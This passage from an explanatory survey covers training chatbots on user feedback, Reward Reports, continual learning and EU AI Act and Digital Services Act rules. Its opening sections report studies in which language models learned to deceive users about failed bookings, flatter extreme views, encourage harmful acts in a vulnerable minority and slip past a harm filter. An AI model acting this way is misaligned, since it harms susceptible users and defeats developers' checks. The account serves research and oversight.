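Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had tested what training on user ratings could lead to. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and the researchers trained it to produce more replies like those with especially good ratings and fewer like those with especially bad ones. They repeated this until ratings stopped rising. The 128,000 starting prompts covered four kinds of conversation:

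| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful desire, such as drug use or theft | To encourage the desire |
| Booking a trip | No mention of a booking error, which the user could not see | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice about a risky first step, such as smoking | A good experience after taking the step | To leave out the drawbacks |
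| Political questions | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

The researchers then repeated the therapy experiment with a more realistic mix of users. Most gave good ratings only to responsible advice, while a minority rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when this minority made up 2 percent of users, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and the others appropriate advice. Background descriptions of the minority suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, but the model also targeted them without these hints.

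A model can learn to give harmful encouragement to the few users who rate it highly, even if most users prefer responsible advice, because it can give different replies to different people. Suppose responsible advice gets a reward of 1 from most users and −1 from the susceptible 2 percent, while harmful encouragement gets −1 from most users and 1 from the susceptible ones. Giving everyone responsible advice yields an average reward of 0.96. Giving harmful encouragement only to the susceptible users raises the average to 1. That increase is small enough to miss, but the reward from each susceptible user rises from −1 to 1.

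### Filters, safety data and benchmarks

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety data to each round of training. This had little effect on harmful behavior in therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up 75 percent of the data. It improved scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which could give developers false confidence. Without the safety data, the model that targeted 2 percent of users scored about the same on these tests as the original model.

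The second approach used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. Several versions were tested, including one that scored harm on a five-point scale and one that used the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every case. In the booking task, it stopped the model from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. In therapy conversations, the filter caught most harmful replies, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline ones that passed.

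The researchers also had a trained model write out private reasoning before it replied. In this reasoning, the model almost always presented harmful advice as being in the user's interest. The reasoning may not reflect how the model chose its reply, so a developer could not rely on it to detect manipulation.

These experiments show what training can produce if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users would. Williams and colleagues chose the 2 percent figure rather than estimating it. They call the advice scenario unrealistic, because simulated users who took a harmful step had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly. They did not run the experiment on people because of the cost and possible ethical problems. The conversations were only one or two exchanges long. Training on up to ten exchanges was unstable and did not noticeably increase harm, so the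 study provides little evidence about slow manipulation.

There is some evidence from people. In a 2024 study by Wen and others, cited by Williams and colleagues, training on human feedback led models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions. The stakes were lower, and the models could not tailor their answers to known individuals.

### Heart reactions at Meta

A live test at Meta found a milder form of the same problem. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a reply from the Meta AI chatbot a heart, called a Love reaction. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to remain active a week or two later. The full reward also included helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The researchers compared three weights for predicted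 hearts, using at least a million prompts for each version:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies with "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one. The model learned to say goodbye more often, and the version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said it repeatedly in reply to gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Users also rarely give hearts to refusals, even when refusing is right, and both versions' safety scores fell.

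Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, so a 28 percent increase means roughly 280 more hearts per million replies. The 95 percent confidence interval for the smaller increase is 0.7 to 18.7 percent, and would probably be wider if it accounted for some prompts coming from the same person. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues did not test whether the model treated vulnerable users differently.

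### Reward models that go out of date

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta project that trained AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team concluded that predicted thumbs-up ratings were unsuitable as a direct reward. Users often skip the rating when a chatbot asks a useful clarifying question, and they tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. Meta used these predictions only to help select training examples, and its main reward came from a model of trained annotators' preferences.

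This model was less accurate on newer data. The version trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5 percent of that month's comparisons of stored conversations, but on only 57.2 percent of October's. Random guessing would give 50 percent. Retraining on the October data raised the figure to 72.1 percent. The drop may have come from different kinds of conversation and reply in the later comparisons rather than from a change in annotators' tastes.

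In an A/B test, training the characters on prompts from the latest model's conversations instead of older models' conversations increased engagement per active user by 10.6 percent.

Training too hard on the annotator-based reward also caused a failure. The reward model scored the twelfth version's replies above its predecessor's 70.7 percent of the time on user conversations, but only 43.7 percent of the time on internal ones. In the live test, engagement per active user fell 2.9 percent. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65 percent as a warning sign. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement, but these tests could not distinguish a character that people enjoyed from one that kept a lonely person talking for too long.

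## Documentation and legal duties for systems that keep learning

The GPT-4o update had already gone wrong when OpenAI first explained publicly that it had added a reward for users' ratings. Researchers have proposed a standard document for recording such choices before release, and European law requires some companies to record and test them.

### Four design choices and their risks

The 2022 white paper by Gilbert and colleagues that introduced the video app also links each of four design choices to a typical harm:

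| Design choice | What the designer decides | Typical harm |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | How far ahead the agent plans | Information flows between people or organizations that should not share it |
| Reward | Which number the agent increases | Reward hacking |
| Information | What the agent can observe and do | Regulatory capture |
| Number of agents | Whether several agents learn together | Goodhart's law |

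A system's planning horizon, or how far ahead it plans, affects its behavior. A self-driving car that plans only a moment ahead may brake hard at every stop sign, while one that plans miles ahead may drive very slowly to save fuel and provoke other drivers. Longer plans also need more data. For example, a recommender that tries to keep both viewers and creators on a platform has to combine information about both groups, and may use what one group reveals to influence the other.

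An agent rewarded for getting closer to the exit of a maze may walk around the maze instead of through it. Gilbert and colleagues suggest removing one part of the reward at a time to find which part causes such behavior.

Regulatory capture usually means that an agency serves the industry it is supposed to regulate. Gilbert and colleagues extend the term to street design, since a company whose cars cope badly with pedestrians may press the city to redesign its streets around the cars' sensors. They also criticize Tesla for switching to cameras alone without documenting how this affected following distance or safety.

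**Number of agents.** Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less useful once people or programs adapt to it. The white paper's example is the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to each other and briefly wiped out about a trillion dollars in market value.

The white paper relies mainly on hypothetical systems, and its pairing of one choice with one harm is too simple. Clickbait is a case of Goodhart's law that can arise with only one recommender. In the earlier gossip example, the app changed the user's taste because it combined a long horizon with a reward for clicks. The four choices work better as a checklist for designers than as a way to classify accidents.

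### What a Reward Report contains

Gilbert and colleagues propose that designers record these choices in a *Reward Report*. Model cards describe trained models, and datasheets describe datasets. A Reward Report describes what a system is optimizing, and the system's owners keep revising the report after launch.

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) gives a template with six parts. A completed report lists measures that the reward leaves out but somebody should watch, and changes in the environment that the agent does not plan for. It also states whether people can contest a decision.

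The last part sets the conditions for revision. The owners choose a regular interval and a list of *update triggers*, such as a safety measure crossing a limit or an authorized group demanding an audit. A changelog records each revision and the reason for it.

The white paper names three groups of readers: trade regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission, agencies that set standards or oversee a particular sector, and civil society organizations. It also predicts that people harmed by a system will use the reports in court as evidence of what its designers could have foreseen.

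### A Reward Report for a bus system

Suppose a city wants to stop its buses from bunching. If buses come every 10 minutes, people who arrive at random wait 5 minutes on average. If the gaps alternate between 2 and 18 minutes, the average wait rises to 8.2 minutes, because more people arrive during the long gaps. The city trains an agent that can hold a bus at certain stops for up to two minutes. Its reward is

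$$r = -(W + 0.5H)$$

where $W$ is the total number of minutes that people spend waiting at stops and $H$ is the total number that passengers spend on held buses. Holding a bus with 20 passengers for two minutes costs 20 points, so it pays only if it saves more than 20 minutes of waiting elsewhere.

A short report on this invented system might read as follows:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| System details | Run by the city bus agency since January. Contact: the control room. |
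| Optimization intent | Goal: shorter waits. Measures outside the reward: passenger numbers, waits in each district and missed driver breaks. Known failure: if people give up and leave a stop, $W$ falls. |
| Institutional interface | Affects riders, drivers and the roads department, whose traffic signals also adapt. Dispatchers can override any hold. Riders can complain to the agency. |
| Implementation | Inputs: bus positions and camera counts at stops. Horizon: one hour. Retrained monthly. Does not model riders who switch to cars. |
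| Evaluation | Simulation, then a six-week switchback experiment. Neither measures long-term changes in ridership. |
| Maintenance | Review every three months, or sooner if waits in any district rise by 10 percent or the signal software changes. |
| Changelog | March: average waits fell by 8 percent but rose by 15 percent in one outer district. The agency added a penalty for waits over 20 minutes. |

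In March the agent was optimizing the reward it had been given. The agency found the problem because it had decided in advance to measure waits by district and had set a limit. A report that said only that staff would "monitor fairness" would have been much less useful.

### Evidence of use since 2022

There is little public evidence that anyone uses Reward Reports to run a deployed system. The paper by Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues includes example reports for the game-playing program MuZero, a traffic-control project, the film recommender MovieLens and Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. Meta's team helped with the BlenderBot report, which includes questions about how often Meta would retrain the model and which outputs would lead Meta to take the chatbot offline.

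The long changelog in the MovieLens report records why the designers replaced a requirement that new users rate 15 films before getting recommendations. Rating the films took 6.8 minutes on average, and 12.6 percent of new users never finished, so the designers replaced the requirement in 2014. The framework is much newer than most of this history, so the example cannot show that a Reward Report led to better decisions. The report also lists "N/A" for required standards of performance and safety.

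The project's website, Reward Reports, lists no company or agency that has adopted the format. In *Deep RL Course*, Lambert teaches the format to students and invites volunteers to write reports on well-known systems, because companies build many of the most influential ones in private. Volunteers can describe such a system from the outside, but they usually can't see its reward or decide when to revise it.

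### Whether a deployed policy should stay fixed

A changelog is easier to keep if the policy changes only when engineers release a new version. Behdin and colleagues argue against this practice, which they call "train-then-fix", because a fixed policy performs worse as conditions change, until somebody notices and retrains it. In their simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a fixed policy failed as friction built up, while one that kept learning maintained its performance.

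Engineers can test a fixed policy at length before release, list its failures and estimate its limits, but an updating policy may behave differently the day after it passes the same tests. Behdin and colleagues describe this objection and reply that a fixed policy is no safer, because it either decays or depends on human intervention, which has its own risks.

Whether a learning policy performs better than a fixed one depends on how fast conditions change. Suppose a fixed policy loses 1 point a week on a 100-point scale and engineers retrain it every 12 weeks, so it averages 6 points below its best. A learning policy that loses 2 points to exploration and noisy updates would do better. But if the fixed policy loses only 0.2 points a week, its average loss is 1.2 points, and it does better than the learning policy. The live results that Behdin and colleagues cite from Lyft and Cursor don't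 show which approach is better, because neither company reported a comparison with a regularly retrained version of the same policy.

The safety argument for fixed policies is also weaker than it seems, because tests before release cannot cover every situation or show how people will respond to the policy over several months. A policy with ten inputs and ten possible levels for each could face ten billion situations. A fixed policy does make accidents easier to investigate, because engineers can run the same policy again.

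Frequent updates create more chances for a bad version to get through. A system that releases a version every five hours, as Cursor has done with Composer, would release 1,752 a year. If each had a 0.1 percent chance of passing its tests with a serious fault, the chance of at least one such release in a year would be 83 percent. With monthly releases at the same risk, it would be 1.2 percent. However, a monthly update may change more and so carry more risk, and a fault in a frequently updated system may last only hours.

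### When the reward can be trusted

Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to systems where a reward signal "exists and can be trusted" after launch. They accept that a home robot may get little feedback and that a failing sensor can corrupt what an agent learns.

Their examples of reliable feedback include click-through rates, revenue and accepted suggestions. A company can measure these accurately, but they are still proxies. A recommender, for example, can raise clicks by changing what people like. When a system influences the people who produce its reward, continued learning can improve its measured performance while making the policy worse by the standard that matters.

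The condition is easier to meet for the bus system because the agent can't stop a camera from detecting waiting riders. But the agent's score still improves when riders give up and leave. The case for continual learning is strongest where the environment changes quickly and the system has little influence over how people judge the result.

### Retraining with checks and a fallback

A middle course lets the agent learn from new data but controls when its updates take effect:

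1. A copy of the policy learns while the approved version stays in use.
2. Engineers test the copy on a fixed set of cases, on recent data and on deliberately altered conditions.
3. The new version runs for a small share of users, or for short periods.
4. Monitoring software switches to a fallback policy if a safety measure crosses its limit.

Behdin and colleagues recommend several of these measures, including live monitoring, fallback policies and artificial changes during development. They accept periodic retraining as a form of continual adaptation, but object that it usually limits the agent to updates that people think to make. That objection matters most where people know little, as in exploring another planet, and matters less for a bus agency, which loses little by waiting a few days for a check.

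The checks catch only the problems they measure, and OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update did not measure sycophancy. A fallback policy also becomes outdated as conditions change. A ride dispatcher that returned in April 2020 to a policy approved in January would have restored estimates from before the pandemic. A simple rule that needs no forecasts may be a better fallback than last season's best policy. Returning to an old policy also does not reverse changes in users' tastes or bring back riders who have bought a car.

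### The AI Act's rules for systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act applies its most detailed duties to "high-risk" systems. Providers must assess and document such a system before it goes into use, and monitor it afterward. The required documentation overlaps with a Reward Report, since it must state what the system optimizes and the reasons for the main design choices. But the documentation is mainly for the authorities, so the public may never see it.

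If a high-risk system keeps learning in use, Article 15 requires its provider to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Suppose a tutoring program wrongly rates students from one school as weak and gives them only easy exercises. It then never collects evidence that they can solve hard ones, so its next update repeats the mistake. The provider could address this by giving every student some harder exercises.

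The rule covers only some of the feedback problems in recommendation and tutoring. It concerns biased outputs, so it does not clearly cover a tutoring program that teaches all students equally badly because it rewards easy success.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left Article 15 unchanged. But it made such loops easier to look for by allowing more companies to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

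Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is an unplanned change that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes that a learning system makes on its own do not count if the provider specified them in advance and included them in the original assessment.

For example, a tutoring company could document that its program will re-estimate the difficulty of exercises every week, and state limits on how far the estimates may move. Updates within those limits would not need a new assessment. Using the program to decide who enters a selective school would change its purpose and require a new assessment.

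This arrangement resembles retraining with checks, but its usefulness depends on how precisely the provider describes future changes. If a company could get approval for "improvements based on user data", almost any drift would count as planned. The assessment is useful only if it sets limits that an authority can check.

### Which education and transport systems the Act covers

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. In education, these include deciding admissions, judging the appropriate level of education for a person, evaluating learning outcomes and detecting cheating. Evaluating learning outcomes counts as high-risk even when the results are used to steer a student's learning, as in many tutoring programs used in schools. Providers can claim an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, but not for systems that profile people.

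In transport, Annex III covers safety components in road traffic management. The European Union narrowed the definition of a safety component in 2026. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only improves efficiency or convenience does not count unless its failure would endanger people.

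The following classifications are likely readings of these rules, not official decisions:

| System, if used in the EU | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Tutoring program that evaluates pupils at a school | High-risk |
| Language app used at home | Probably outside the education category |
| Learned speed limits meant to prevent crashes | High-risk |
| Bus holding meant only to reduce waits | Not high-risk unless failure endangers people |
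| Ride matching based on each driver's past behavior | May be high-risk under the employment rules |
| Driving software in a car | Mainly subject to vehicle law |

The entry on ride matching comes from a different part of Annex III. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists task allocation among the high-risk employment uses. The Act limits this category to allocation based on a person's behavior or characteristics. A system like Lyft's, which treats drivers as identical when it estimates the value of locations, may be easier to keep outside the category than one that predicts whether a particular driver will refuse a trip.

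The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (Legal 500, 2026) gives the amended dates as December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. The European Union attributed the delay largely to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities.

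*Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, from the European transport partnership ERTICO, gives vehicle safety components as an example of what the 2028 date covers. This can mislead, because vehicle laws are in Section B of Annex I. Most of the AI Act's duties do not apply directly to products covered by that section, and the EU has to write similar requirements into the vehicle laws themselves.

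Systems already in use before the relevant date fall under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterward, although those intended for public authorities must eventually comply anyway. It is unclear how this applies to continual learning. A dispatcher launched in 2026 might have entirely different parameters by 2029 but the same learning algorithm and reward. If only the algorithm and reward count as its design, the system could avoid the high-risk duties indefinitely.

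### The Digital Services Act and recommenders

Annex III does not generally cover entertainment feeds. The AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques, in force since February 2025, can apply to them, but only where the manipulation causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Digital Services Act, another EU law, imposes more direct duties.

That law requires online platforms, except small ones, to explain in their terms the main factors behind their recommendations, why some matter more than others, and how users can change them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties:

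- They must assess systemic risks every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment covers mental health, children and elections, and has to consider the recommender's design.
- They must reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit each year.
- They must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to judge someone's interests or behavior. A chronological list of posts from followed accounts can meet this requirement.

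These duties leave gaps for systems that change often. A platform can truthfully say that it uses predicted watch time and survey ratings even if it changes their weights every week. An annual assessment may describe a model the company has since replaced hundreds of times. The option without profiling helps only people who choose it. In the experiment on X, turning off the algorithm did not measurably reverse its effects on political attitudes.

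Courts and regulators have begun to enforce the EU's Digital Services Act against recommenders. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make its feeds without profiling easier to select and to stop switching Dutch users back to the profiled version. In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the law, €120 million against X, though for misleading verification badges, poor advertising records and obstacles to researchers, not for its recommender. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, citing endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the personalized recommender. TikTok can respond before any final decision.

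Under the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, authorities overseeing AI built into a very large platform start from the risk assessment and audit under the Digital Services Act. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising such systems under the AI Act. The Office can inspect companies and impose continuing penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover.

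### Harm from several companies' systems

Both laws assign duties mainly to one company for one system or service. Suppose a residential street can carry 100 extra cars an hour, and two navigation apps each learn to send 70 cars an hour down it during a traffic jam. Each company's test shows that the street can handle the cars its app sends, but together the apps send 140 an hour and the street becomes blocked.

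The AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring that monitoring of a high-risk system include its interaction with other AI systems "where relevant". But neither navigation company can see the other's routes, and a route planner intended only to save time is unlikely to be high-risk. The Digital Services Act has a similar limit. If creators make angrier videos because several platforms reward them, each platform can assess its own contribution without anyone measuring the combined effect.

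Competition law may also fail to cover pricing algorithms that separately learn to keep prices high. It generally requires an agreement or some form of coordination between companies, and the sellers using these algorithms may have neither.

Gilbert and colleagues recommend that designers of interacting agents show that losses cannot spread beyond a set limit and specify the simulations they used, so that regulators can check the results. They admit that documenting how agents will adapt to one another is beyond current theory. A company also can't simulate a competitor's policy it has never seen, so a regulator would probably have to collect the policies, or data on their behavior, and run the joint test itself.

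Limits on the shared environment require less information. After the flash crash, US regulators introduced automatic pauses in the trading of individual stocks whose prices move too sharply. The pauses work even if nobody knows whose algorithm started the fall. A city could similarly cap through traffic on the residential street, regardless of which app sends it there.
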